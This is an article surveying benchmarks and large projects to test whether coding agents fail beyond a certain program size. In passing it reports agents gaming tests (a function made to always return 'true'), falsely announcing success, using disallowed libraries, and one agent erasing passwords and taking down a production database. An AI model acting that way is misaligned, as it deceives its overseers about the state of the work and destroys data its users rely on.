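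Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes two such comparisons, in which agents completed fewer tasks when they built on agent-written code. In the first, CodeThread, standard measures of maintainability did not explain the difference. In the second, SWE-Maintain, two thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests. Where the inherited code passed those tests, agents had no detectable disadvantage. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from uncorrected faults, as in the repair calculation above, and less from untidy structure.

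### Projects that adopted Cursor

SlopCodeBench leaves out the people who normally review and repair an agent's work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied real projects whose developers had started using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It identified 806 such projects on GitHub from configuration files that Cursor users add, matched them with 1,380 similar projects without those files, and compared how the two groups changed over time. If both groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, any extra change in the first group is an effect of Cursor.

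In the first month, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. After two months, this gain had disappeared. The decline in quality lasted longer. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% on average, and code complexity rose by 42%. The amount of duplicated code did not change significantly.

Most of the increase in warnings and complexity came from projects using Cursor growing faster. After accounting for growth, He and colleagues found no effect of Cursor on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects.

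The researchers also found that projects added code more slowly after their complexity and warnings increased. This effect seems too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared. By their estimate, complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain. They consider it very plausible that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. Projects continued to add code faster in months when developers were still editing their Cursor configuration.

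The data end in August 2025, and many of the projects adopted Cursor when its agent was new or not yet the default. Many developers in both groups also used other AI tools. The results are therefore better evidence about how teams worked with early agents than about what current agents can maintain.

### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

HumanLayer, a company that makes tools for programming with agents, ran agents with light supervision for three or four months, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*. The company deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The codebase grew to between 30,000 and 40,000 lines and included a very complicated arrangement of four programs that exchanged messages in several ways. HumanLayer eventually abandoned the whole codebase.

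In the talk *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (Horthy, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dex Horthy, says that the company stopped reading its agents' code in July 2025 and eventually hit a fault that the agents couldn't fix. While the site was down, the developers had to search through code that they hadn't read for three months. The proposed size limit predicts this kind of failure, which occurred here in a program less than a tenth as large as the illustrative 450,000 lines.

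But it is one company's experience with the models of 2025, and HumanLayer sells software that keeps people involved in agents' work. Neither account describes what the agents believed about the code when they failed to fix it. Since the company deliberately left bad code in place, the result also doesn't show what agents could have maintained with regular repairs.

HumanLayer later ran newer models on six SlopCodeBench problems with 30 stages in total. Fable and Sol each passed 10 stages strictly, about twice the leaderboard rate, which shows how much the score depends on which problems are chosen. Horthy cautions that the sample is small, but every model accumulated defects as the problems went on.

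The software company StrongDM also tried to build software without writing any code by hand. By its own account, it didn't get very far until it added tests. Even then, its agent took shortcuts, such as making a function always return "true" to pass a narrow test, and the company had to look for broader checks. Its difficulty was checking the agent's work, which is a different problem from whether the agent understood the code.

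### Whether misunderstanding causes the decay

Bad structure can come from misunderstanding the code. An agent that doesn't know about an existing function may write it again, and one that doesn't understand why a module exists may bypass it. But several of the examples seem to have other causes.

In the circuit simulator, Opus 4.5 needed a function for reading numbers that could also contain an unknown digit. The program already had a 65-line function for reading ordinary numbers. The agent wrote a second function with the same structure, the same formula for recognising numbers and the same error messages, instead of adding an option to the first. It could hardly have reproduced all of this without having read the first function, so it seems to have known about the code and chosen to copy it. Both functions stayed in the program for the remaining stages.

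The quality prompt supports this interpretation. It contained no information about the particular program, yet erosion in GPT-5.5's code fell by more than half. Much of the complexity must therefore have come from the model's default way of writing code rather than from factual errors.

Horthy blames training, in which developers reward a model when its code passes the tests but don't penalize it for a poor design that causes trouble months later. He admits he can't prove that models haven't improved at maintaining code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes another possible cause. Some training methods reward longer answers, which might also lead to longer code, but the review found no study that measured this directly.

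Bad code may also spread even when the agent understands it correctly. Horthy argues that agents imitate the patterns they find in a codebase, so one poor decision leads to more like it. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in models without reasoning, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in coding agents.

*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026) gives the best argument that misunderstanding plays a role. Because the agent loses its conversation between stages, it can't tell which parts of its design were deliberate and which were accidental, and it may add a patch because that seems safer than reorganising code whose purpose it doesn't know. Naur thought documentation could never fully convey the reason for code, which is what the agent lacks here. An agent could leave itself notes among the files, but the standard prompt doesn't include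 an instruction to do so. Comparing agents with and without such notes would test the argument, but SlopCodeBench doesn't include that comparison.

Newer agents also repeat code they could have reused. Dobler (2026), in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, reports that they write better code than before but rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of their solutions. It is impossible to tell from the finished code whether they overlooked those functions or found it easier to write new ones.

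Decay in the code could also cause misunderstanding. A function with a complexity of 92 has many more paths to trace than one with 13, and models predict the behaviour of code less accurately when it involves more decisions or more lines. An agent might then misread its own tangled function and break something. SlopCodeBench's failed regression tests should include cases like this. Finding them would mean going through the agents' logs to check whether a false claim about the old code came before the change that broke it, which none of these studies did.

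## Tests in which agents build whole programs

In SlopCodeBench, programs start small and grow in stages. Other benchmarks give an agent the whole task at once, which is usually to recreate an existing open-source program. Researchers know the size of the original, so they can look for a size at which agents start to fail.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a working program and its documentation, but not its source code. The agent had to write a new program that behaved the same way, in any language and with any design. It could run the original on any input and see the output. File permissions kept it from inspecting the machine code, and it had no internet access. Hidden tests then compared the two programs' output and the files they created.

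The agent therefore has to find out what the program does before it can rebuild it. If the original were the shop program, the agent could request a French invoice for 100, see a total of 120 and infer a tax rate of 20%. It would have to try a charity to learn that charities pay no tax.

The original programs in the 200 tasks range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. A typical task has 770 hidden tests. When the paper appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models had passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks, and six of the nine did not reach 95% on any task.

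All the models tended to do better on small command-line tools, such as fzf, which searches a list as the user types. They did badly on FFmpeg, an audio and video converter with about 486,000 lines of code, and on the PHP interpreter, which has about 278,000.

These agents had up to six hours, but they submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically used 17 commands and wrote nearly all its code in one step. The low scores therefore don't show how much these models could have built if they had kept working.

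Yang, Lieret and colleagues also examined the code from the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The typical solution had 1,173 lines in three files, while the original had 3,068 lines in 15. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a quarter as many functions as the originals had, and its functions were 46% longer on average. By Parnas's argument, such designs should make later changes harder, but ProgramBench doesn't test this because it scores each program only once.

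Newer models do much better. In *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, SuanNi reports that GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass a task completely. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was passing an average of 90.7% of the hidden tests on ten randomly chosen tasks. Agents now reproduce most of the tested behaviour of many of these programs, although a program that passes 90% of its tests can still lack an important feature.

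### When the specification is complete

In *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), agents received an empty folder and a written specification, typically about 17,000 characters long, so they did not have to discover what the program should do. Software engineers worked with a model to write the specifications and hidden tests, and checked that every tested behaviour was either in the specification or followed from a common convention.

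The benchmark has 186 tasks in 11 programming languages. The median original program has 7,360 lines, and 80% have between about 2,400 and 25,500. A program has to pass all its tests, typically 38.

The table shows pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, for eight of the thirteen models. For comparison, Ding and colleagues ran the same models on NL2Repo-Bench, an older set of 104 Python tasks that also provides written specifications.

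| Model | E2E-SWE | NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.1% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 13.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11.7% | 8.7% |

On E2E-SWE, Opus 5 solved three times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Some of the difference may come from Opus 5's higher reasoning setting, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both solved more tasks when they reasoned more.

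Memorization seems to explain little of the progress. In 25 tasks, more than half of Opus 5's code consisted of 12-token sequences that also appeared in the original code. Opus 5 solved these tasks 9.6 percentage points more often than the others, which adds only about 1.3 points to its overall score. For Fable 5, such overlap made almost no difference.

### How flawed tasks can look like a size limit

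Every model did worse on NL2Repo-Bench, although its programs are smaller, so program size can't explain the lower scores. The median original program has between 1,500 and 4,000 lines. Ding and colleagues suggest that vague requirements and overly strict tests make many of the tasks effectively impossible. NL2Repo-Bench uses the original projects' tests, which may call internal helper functions that a correct new version doesn't need. Ding and colleagues didn't audit the tasks, so this explanation is an inference.

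Audits of other benchmarks have found many such flaws. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing. OpenAI found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious problems that could cause a correct repair to fail.

A few bad tests distort results far more when a task requires passing every test. If 1% of tests wrongly reject correct behaviour, and these are scattered at random, a task with 38 tests has a 68% chance of containing no bad test. With 770 tests, the chance is about one in 2,300. Because larger programs usually have more tests, even a perfect agent would seem to reach a size limit.

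To check their benchmark, E2E-SWE, Ding and colleagues had Opus 5 examine the failures in 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts, it attributed at least one failure to the task, but only 16 of these attempts would otherwise have succeeded. By this estimate, flawed tasks explain few of the failures. But Opus 5 was also one of the four models, and it may have misread some specifications the same way when judging the failures as when attempting the tasks.

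Some of ProgramBench's tests may depend on rare behaviour that an agent without the source code has little reason to try, because the agent that wrote the tests could read that code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues found no test that used an undocumented option. They also point out that an agent can discover any tested behaviour by running the same command on the original program. But the agent still has to think of the right input.

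Opus 4.6 solved 22.6% of the tasks in E2E-SWE and none in ProgramBench, although the original programs in ProgramBench are typically only slightly larger. In ProgramBench, agents must discover the requirements and pass many more tests, which explains the gap better than program size does.

### Why passing every test gets harder

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *Zero2Repo* how often agents fail by a small margin. Their 17 tasks describe the required behaviour and give the exact names and inputs that the tests will use. The researchers ran each of 18 combinations of model and harness once on each task.

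GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness solved 15 of the 17 tasks, the most of any combination of model and harness. On the remaining two, it passed 505 of 507 tests and 308 of 320. Claude Opus 5.5 in the OpenCode harness solved 14 tasks and failed only one of 388 tests on another. The table shows the results of all 306 attempts.

| Result | Attempts |
|---|---:|
| Passed every test | 134 |
| Failed, passing at least 99% of tests | 23 |
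| Failed, passing 95% to 99% | 57 |
| Failed, passing 90% to 95% | 15 |
| Failed, passing less than 90% | 26 |
| No complete test result | 51 |

Most of the 51 attempts without a complete result reached the two-hour limit or ended before the agent submitted anything, so they don't show how much of the program the agent had built.

The earlier calculation with n steps also applies to n tests. If an agent passes each test independently with the same probability, that probability must be 98.2% for the agent to have an even chance of passing all 38 tests in a typical E2E-SWE task. It must be 99.91% for the 770 tests in a typical ProgramBench task, and 99.995% for the more than 14,000 tests for the PHP interpreter. An agent can therefore solve small tasks and fail large ones even if it handles each requirement equally well in both.

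Tests aren't independent, because one missed rule can make several fail. On a Zero2Repo task to build a library for the YAML data format, three attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each failed two of the 507 tests. Three other attempts, including both by Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed them all, so current models can implement the behaviour that the failed attempts missed.

A small remaining fault also matters less outside a benchmark, where a user could report it and the agent might fix it easily. The proposed limit on size would hold only if repairs couldn't keep up with new faults, and failing one test in 388 doesn't show that.

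### Missing requirements and missing checks

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of missing information from that of program size. They wrote a full specification for each of 480 programs, then made three less complete versions of it. The tests stayed the same, and the agent could ask a simulated user for the omitted details.

Agents scored highest when they had the full specification. When requirements were missing, asking questions recovered only part of the lost score. Missing requirements therefore lower scores even when the program is no larger. But agents that recovered more requirements didn't always pass more tests. According to Peng, Huang and colleagues, the main difficulty was keeping track of the answers and turning them into a coherent program.

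In ProgramBench, agents could run the original program to find missing information, but they often stopped too soon. Lyu, Yin and Zhang read 17 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard tasks. In every run, the agent stopped immediately after one of its own checks passed. When rebuilding skeema, a database tool, it never tested a connection to a database.

The researchers then added an instruction to try all the original program's commands and options before writing any code, and to compare the results at the end. On atlas, a tool for managing the structure of databases, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47% of the hidden tests to 75%. Across the hard tasks, the average gain was 6.7 points but the median was 1.3, because the instruction helped much more on a few tasks than on the rest.

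GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% on atlas without the instruction. It worked for about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard tasks before stopping, and the instruction no longer raised its average score. The earlier 47% was therefore well below the limit of what an agent could build. That score also doesn't necessarily mean the agent misunderstood its own code, because an agent can know exactly what its code does without knowing that the original program does something else.

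### When dividing the work helps

Lyu, Yin and Zhang also tested whether several agents can build a program better than one. A main agent could delegate work to as many as 20 subagents, each with its own conversation but all working on the same files. On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, delegating raised the average score by 1.2 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, and cost roughly three times as much. Repeating the same run could change a task's score by about 7 points, so results for individual tasks are uncertain.

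The gain was larger on 16 hard tasks, where it averaged 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 2.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the older model's gain came from additional checking, which the newer model already did by itself.

Dividing the code may also help. In longer experiments, the researchers told agents to continue whenever they stopped, for up to 20 hours. One task was to rebuild delta, a tool that shows the differences between versions of a file. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. The group wrote 22 files, and its pass rate on the tests was 16.2 percentage points higher. The group was still clearly ahead at equal cost.

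But on lightningcss, which compresses website style sheets, GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote one file and did about as well alone as with subagents. So the evidence that a modular design helped comes mainly from delta.

### When the parts don't fit

Agents that divide up a program can also leave out a part that none of them takes responsibility for. In an extra experiment, a group of agents rebuilt the interpreter for the Lua language. The main agent wrote the core and assigned nine libraries to subagents. Two of the libraries could do most of their work on their own but needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that the group failed and a single agent passed.

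Coupling also caused failures within the code that one agent controlled. While rebuilding solar, a compiler for the Solidity language, the main agent added code to reject invalid input. The new code rejected any quoted text followed by a line break, and every line that imports another file ends that way. The agent then ran 27 checks, but they all passed because they used only one-line programs.

As in the failure of `charity_invoice`, a change for one purpose damaged other features that used the same code. Lyu, Yin and Zhang found this pattern in 15 of the 27 breakages by single agents whose causes they could identify, and in 15 of the 22 by groups. In 14 of those 15 group failures, the agent tested its change, but not on any input that the change had broken. The researchers don't report whether the agents had a false belief about the code or overlooked the other inputs.

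Such damage usually didn't accumulate in these experiments, but the agents could check their work against the original program. Scores sometimes fell sharply, though most of the affected tests later passed again. Over the long runs, progress generally slowed but didn't become a steady decline.

The researchers also cleared a single agent's conversation every three hours, leaving it with only the files. In all six comparisons, this agent improved faster in the first hour after clearing than one that kept its conversation. On delta, the agent that kept its conversation spent that hour on the one unfinished item in its notes, while the cleared agent checked more of the program. An agent could still understand the code well enough to improve it without the conversation, and losing the conversation may have helped it look beyond its earlier plan.

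### Success by program size

ProgramBench rates difficulty by the original program's number of lines and runtime dependencies (the outside packages it needs while running). *SpecFirst* (2026) counts 28 easy, 143 medium and 29 hard tasks, although the version used by Lyu, Yin and Zhang has only 18 hard ones. The table compares single agents' scores on 30 randomly chosen tasks, a third of them hard, with their scores on 16 of the hard tasks. Each score is the average percentage of hidden tests passed.

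| Model | 30 random tasks | 16 hard tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5 | 73.5 |

Agents reproduced a smaller share of the larger programs' behaviour, so the effect of size isn't only due to requiring a perfect score. But GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the hard tasks, though its overall average was only about three points higher, partly because one unusually poor run lowered it by about 2.5 points. So how difficult large programs are depends on the model and how much it checks.

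The 207 high-scoring runs in the original ProgramBench study show a similar relationship. The programs agents had to recreate in those runs had a median of 3,068 lines, compared with 8,635 for the whole benchmark, so the older models succeeded mainly on smaller programs.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because a larger program usually also has more features to discover, more dependencies and more connections between its parts. The lost tests on solar and Lua show that those connections can cause failures, but nobody has measured how much of the overall decline they explain. The ICAE-Bench experiment isolates the effect of missing requirements, but no comparable experiment varies how connected the parts are while keeping size and requirements constant.

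Ding and colleagues looked instead at the size of the code that agents wrote. Each model's successful and unsuccessful programs spanned the whole range of sizes, with no strong relationship between size and success. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 wrote similar amounts of code, although Sonnet 5 solved nearly twice as many tasks. Ding and colleagues conclude that the number of lines mostly reflects a model's coding style. These findings are compatible with the ProgramBench results, because an agent can write a short program for a large task by leaving features out.

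Most of these programs are also small enough for an agent to read in full. At ten tokens a line, even a copy of a 25,500-line original would take up about 255,000 tokens, or about a quarter of a context window of one million tokens. In the long experiments on delta, lightningcss and solar, the groups using GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a median of 16,130 lines and passed a median of 94% of the tests. These results are evidence against a limit of a few thousand lines, but they reveal little about programs too large for an agent to read in full.

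## Large programs agents have built in practice

Companies and individual programmers have also had agents build programs of 100,000 lines or more, enough to fill or exceed a context window of one million tokens. These projects are the most direct evidence of what agents can build at that size, but they aren't controlled experiments. Their makers chose the tasks and decided what to publish, and outsiders have examined only a few of the results.

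### Cursor's web browser

In January 2026 Cursor, the company behind the code editor, announced that its agents had built a web browser. Lin, the engineer in charge, reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code in close to a week. A browser has to turn a page's text into a picture, following long, published standards, and run the JavaScript programs many pages contain.

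In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes starting with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of its work and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then tried a group of equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty of them did about as much work as one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks. In the final design, planning agents divided the work into tasks and gave each one to a worker, which had its own copy of the code and reported back when it finished.

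At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once, according to *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview with Lin. Nobody could steer a run after it started, but Lin rewrote the instructions between runs. The agents could check their work using the published web standards, reference images to compare with screenshots, and the compiler for Rust, the language they used. The compiler rejects many mistakes before the program runs, including calls to functions that don't exist.

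In the interview, Lin showed the browser loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow to appear. JavaScript didn't work, because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. The agents had also taken some components from existing libraries, although the browser was supposed to be new. Lin blamed the instructions, which hadn't specified what the agents had to write themselves. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

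Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code didn't compile. The attempt ended with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits (recorded changes to the code) compiled cleanly.

Lin allowed some of these errors deliberately. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, a single typing mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin then let agents commit small errors, which others usually fixed soon afterwards. By Lin's account, the error rate stayed small and constant. With hundreds of agents at work, that can still mean there is nearly always an error somewhere, and Lin suggested a final clean-up before any release. The test also covered only 100 commits, or six minutes of work at the peak rate of about 1,000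 commits an hour, so it doesn't show that the browser never compiled, and Willison had tried the browser himself within a week.

A compiler reports most of the errors Lin describes. Lin gives no figures for features that still compiled but no longer worked correctly, the kind of fault `charity_invoice` introduced.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the browser's more than three million lines of code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. The architecture scored 2.1 because its components depended heavily on each other. The firm expects a change to take about four times as long as in a program that scores 4. It sells the measuring tool, and it didn't test how quickly agents could change the code. But the scores suggest high coupling, which should make each change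 depend on more facts about the code.

Lin also found that the first version's design was unsuitable for a full browser. In a later run, agents reorganised the code into many self-contained parts. This badly broke the program, but the agents had most of it working again after a few days. This is some evidence that agents can recover from a bad design, at least when they have clear instructions and a lot of computing power. Software Improvement Group cites an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens for the original experiment, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

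Line count is a poor guide to what the agents achieved. Willison later described a browser of 20,000 lines that one engineer built with one agent in three days, and it could display basic pages well. Among Cursor's other large projects, The Decoder lists an unfinished Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million lines and an unfinished Excel clone with 1.6 million, but these totals don't show how much of either program worked.

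### A C compiler that reached its model's limit

The next large project, a C compiler, had a much stricter test of success. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of Rust could compile Linux, an operating system kernel with millions of lines of code, for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

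Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, specified some of the compiler's design and spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, but didn't write its code. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so the agents had to keep notes on the state of the project. One agent's job was to merge duplicated code, while others looked after the documentation and the overall design.

Work on the test suites was easy to divide, since each agent could take a different failing test. Compiling Linux was harder to divide because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by having the harness compile most of Linux with GCC, an established C compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the bug had to involve those files, so different agents could work on different bugs.

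Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic tests to block such changes, but new features and repairs kept breaking old ones, and attempts to remove the compiler's remaining limitations only partly succeeded. Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

The agents never got the compiler to produce a small enough version of the 16-bit code that Linux needs to start on some processors. Their version was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32, so the compiler called GCC for that step. It also used GCC's tools for the final stages of producing a program, because its own were still faulty. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisations turned off.

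The proposed limit on size predicts these frequent regressions. But Carlini doesn't report what the agents believed about the code before they broke it. They may have misread it, or understood it and failed to consider every case.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code and its history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found a coherent textbook design that the agents had laid out almost at once and kept throughout, and he took this as evidence that a model can maintain the architecture of a whole system. He found weaknesses where the agents seemed to have worked towards passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its tests. Such a failure would come from what the tests measured, and it could occur even if the agents understood their own code perfectly.

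### Larger programs with newer models

Later projects have gone well beyond 100,000 lines. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) presents Genesis, a system in which each agent works on one part of the code, proposes a change and stops. The system adds only the changes it accepts to the project's history, and the next agent starts from there. With the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash, Genesis produced a C compiler of about 250,000 lines in a little over 120 hours, for $44 in model charges.

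The compiler passed all of c-testsuite, a public collection of small C programs, and most tests from two other sources. Passing these tests is easier than compiling Linux, so the price isn't directly comparable with Carlini's $20,000. In a second compiler project, which used the model GLM 5.2, the agents were repeatedly replaced during development, and the program still passed all its tests. This is evidence against Naur's view that a program stops being maintainable when its builders leave, although a C compiler has an unusually complete written specification.

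In October 2026 the programmer Senko Rašić asked Claude to build another web browser. Rašić (2026) reports in *AI is building me a web browser* that after seven weeks the browser had about 400,000 lines of code, plus 500,000 lines of tests. At ten tokens a line, the code alone would be about four million tokens, more than any agent could read at once.

Rašić says which websites should work and makes no technical decisions. When Claude asks a technical question, Rašić always tells it to do what it recommends. Rašić doesn't know Rust and has never looked at the code. The agents are not allowed to copy code from existing browsers, but they can run Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and observe what it does. The agents' browser places all 2,745 elements on the BBC's page within two pixels of where Chromium puts them.

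The project nearly failed in its first days. Several agents worked in parallel on different features, edited the same files and spent much of their time resolving conflicts. Rašić told Claude to finish one feature at a time, including its tests, before starting the next. After that, work went smoothly, and Rašić had seen no maintenance problems by the time the browser reached 400,000 lines.

Rašić now uses the program regularly to read websites. It still has trouble with complex JavaScript applications, and supporting the many features they need will take much longer. No independent reviewer has examined the code, and Rašić can notice only faults that affect the pages visited. Claude may also have broken and repaired many features without Rašić knowing. Even so, agents have extended the program for weeks without technical help, although it is too large to fit in a context window. This is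 evidence against a limit below 400,000 lines for current models under these conditions.

The table compares the four projects. Rašić used spare capacity on a subscription, so the cost shown is an estimate of what the work would have cost at normal prices.

| Project | Lines | Agents | Time | Cost | Source of correct behaviour |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---|
| Cursor's browser | over 1 million | up to 2,000 at once | about a week | several million dollars (estimate) | web standards, reference images |
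| Carlini's compiler | 100,000 | 16 at once | two weeks | $20,000 | test suites, GCC |
| Genesis compiler | 250,000 | over 1,000 short runs | over 120 hours | $44 | test suites |
| Rašić's browser | 400,000 | one at a time, with subagents | seven weeks | $7,000–$10,000 | Chromium |

### Rebuilt games and office software

In autumn 2026, many people began using agents to recreate commercial software. Some rebuilt video games by decompilation, which means working out source code from the finished program. Hobbyists do this to modify old games or run them on new machines. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a website where these hobbyists shared tools and tracked progress, announced that it was closing.

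A moderately large game used to take several contributors years to rebuild. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, says models such as GPT-6 Astra can greatly speed this up, given the right guidance, human input and code review. Encounter also complains that people race to release ports that barely work, so the number of rebuilt games doesn't show how many are good.

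The usual goal on decomp.dev was a matching decompilation, in which the new source code compiles to exactly the same machine instructions as the original game. An agent can rewrite one function, compile it and compare the result with the original instructions. The comparison fails if the agent has misread the function in a way that changes the instructions, but it can't detect a false name or comment, because neither affects them. A rebuilt game can run correctly while false names and comments in its source code mislead the next person or agent who modifies it.

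Other people copied programs by observing how the programs behaved. Koebler reports mostly functional clones of Adobe's design programs and Microsoft Office. According to TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI has now created Word*, one developer used Claude Opus 5.5 to replicate Word, Excel and PowerPoint, after doing the same with Adobe products. A "mostly functional" clone could still lack many details, and an office program can have thousands of features that most users never touch.

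### What an original program provides

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes the wave of rebuilt software partly to agents having an original program to check their work against. The original shows what the new program should do, so the agent needn't guess at missing requirements, and comparing the two reveals faults the agent had no reason to suspect. In the earlier calculation, this lowers q, the share of facts that an agent gets wrong without noticing, and raises r, the number of old faults it can repair. If the agent can compare one function or file at a time, as in matching decompilation or Carlini's work with GCC, it also needs to know less about the rest of the program to find the cause of a fault.

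Suppose the shop program were replacing an older one, and an agent compared the two after every change. After a charity sale, the old program would still charge an ordinary French customer 120 and the new one only 100. The agent would see that something was wrong even if it still believed that `load_settings` returned a fresh copy.

However, the old program couldn't show what a charity should pay if it had no such feature. An existing program can show which behaviour has changed but not which changes its owner wants, so translating a program is easier to check than extending it. At the software company OrangeLoops, one developer and a group of agents translated the company's iPhone app, about 90,000 lines long, for Android phones, using the old code as the specification. OrangeLoops' *The Rise of Agentic Programming* reports that after two weeks they had 40,000 lines of new code, with most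 of the interface and much of the logic in place, and the app was about to enter testing.

Similarly, Genesis rewrote over 100,000 lines of scientific Fortran code as nearly 90,000 lines of Rust, and the new version ran faster on all six calculations that Cheng timed.

Cursor's agents spent over three weeks converting part of the company's own code from the Solid interface library to React, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The new version passed the company's automatic tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Tests cover only what someone thought to check, and users may rely on other behaviour.

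When a company wants new behaviour from a program, some of the requirements may exist only in people's heads. For example, the code and tests may not specify whether a refund should include the tax if the customer became a registered charity after placing the order. An agent can understand every line of the program and still make the wrong choice. *AI Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that Birgitta Boeckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks saw a related problem with agents' judgment when they raised a program's memory limit instead of finding out why it was running out of memory. OrangeLoops likewise found that agents tried to fix hardware faults by changing the software.

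### Companies whose code comes mostly from AI

Agents now do much of the work on large programs inside companies, where they have to extend existing code for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by June 2026 the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. *AI Coding Agents in 2026* reports that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code.

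People still directed that work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, ran five or more streams of work at once, planned each task before coding began, and recorded the agents' mistakes in an instruction file so later sessions would avoid them. Anthropic wrote in June that agents could delegate hours of work to other agents but couldn't yet design and develop their own successors without people. At Modular, a company that makes software for running AI models, Lattner expects engineers to understand and check AI-written code as thoroughly as their own.

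These cases show that a company can keep developing its products while agents write most of the code. Reviewers may catch mistakes that would otherwise accumulate, so we can't tell from these cases how large a program agents could maintain alone. The amount of code shipped also measures only output, and the earlier study of projects that adopted Cursor showed that an increase in output can fade within months.

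Some programmers review far less. Steve Yegge, a former engineer at Amazon and Google, used agents to build Beads, a program that records tasks for other agents to work on. Yegge says it has 225,000 lines of code and that he has never looked at them. He also built Gas Town, which coordinates 20 to 30 agents at a time. One user reported that Gas Town had accepted changes that failed tests, and an agent once erased passwords and took down Yegge's production database for two days. A better explanation of the code wouldn't necessarily have prevented either problem. A rule that blocks changes with failing tests would have prevented the first, and stricter limits on what agents may do could have prevented the second.

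### Thresholds at 40,000, 60,000 or 100,000 lines

Programmers sometimes say that agents start to struggle at 40,000, 60,000 or 100,000 lines of code. OrangeLoops makes the clearest case for 100,000. In its experience, at around that size small changes start to break unrelated parts of the program, and progress slows. The company says that by then neither the developers nor the agents clearly understand the whole system. This is close to the hypothesis that wrong explanations limit the size of the programs agents can build.

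OrangeLoops based this on its work with Claude Code and Codex in early 2026. It didn't publish counts of broken features at different sizes or a comparison between projects. It thinks the right tools and methods for larger systems may not exist yet. Carlini's compiler ran into similar trouble at 100,000 lines during the same months, which makes the report more credible. But two projects that struggled at about the same size don't establish a general threshold, especially since one was an optimising compiler, a notoriously intricate kind of program.

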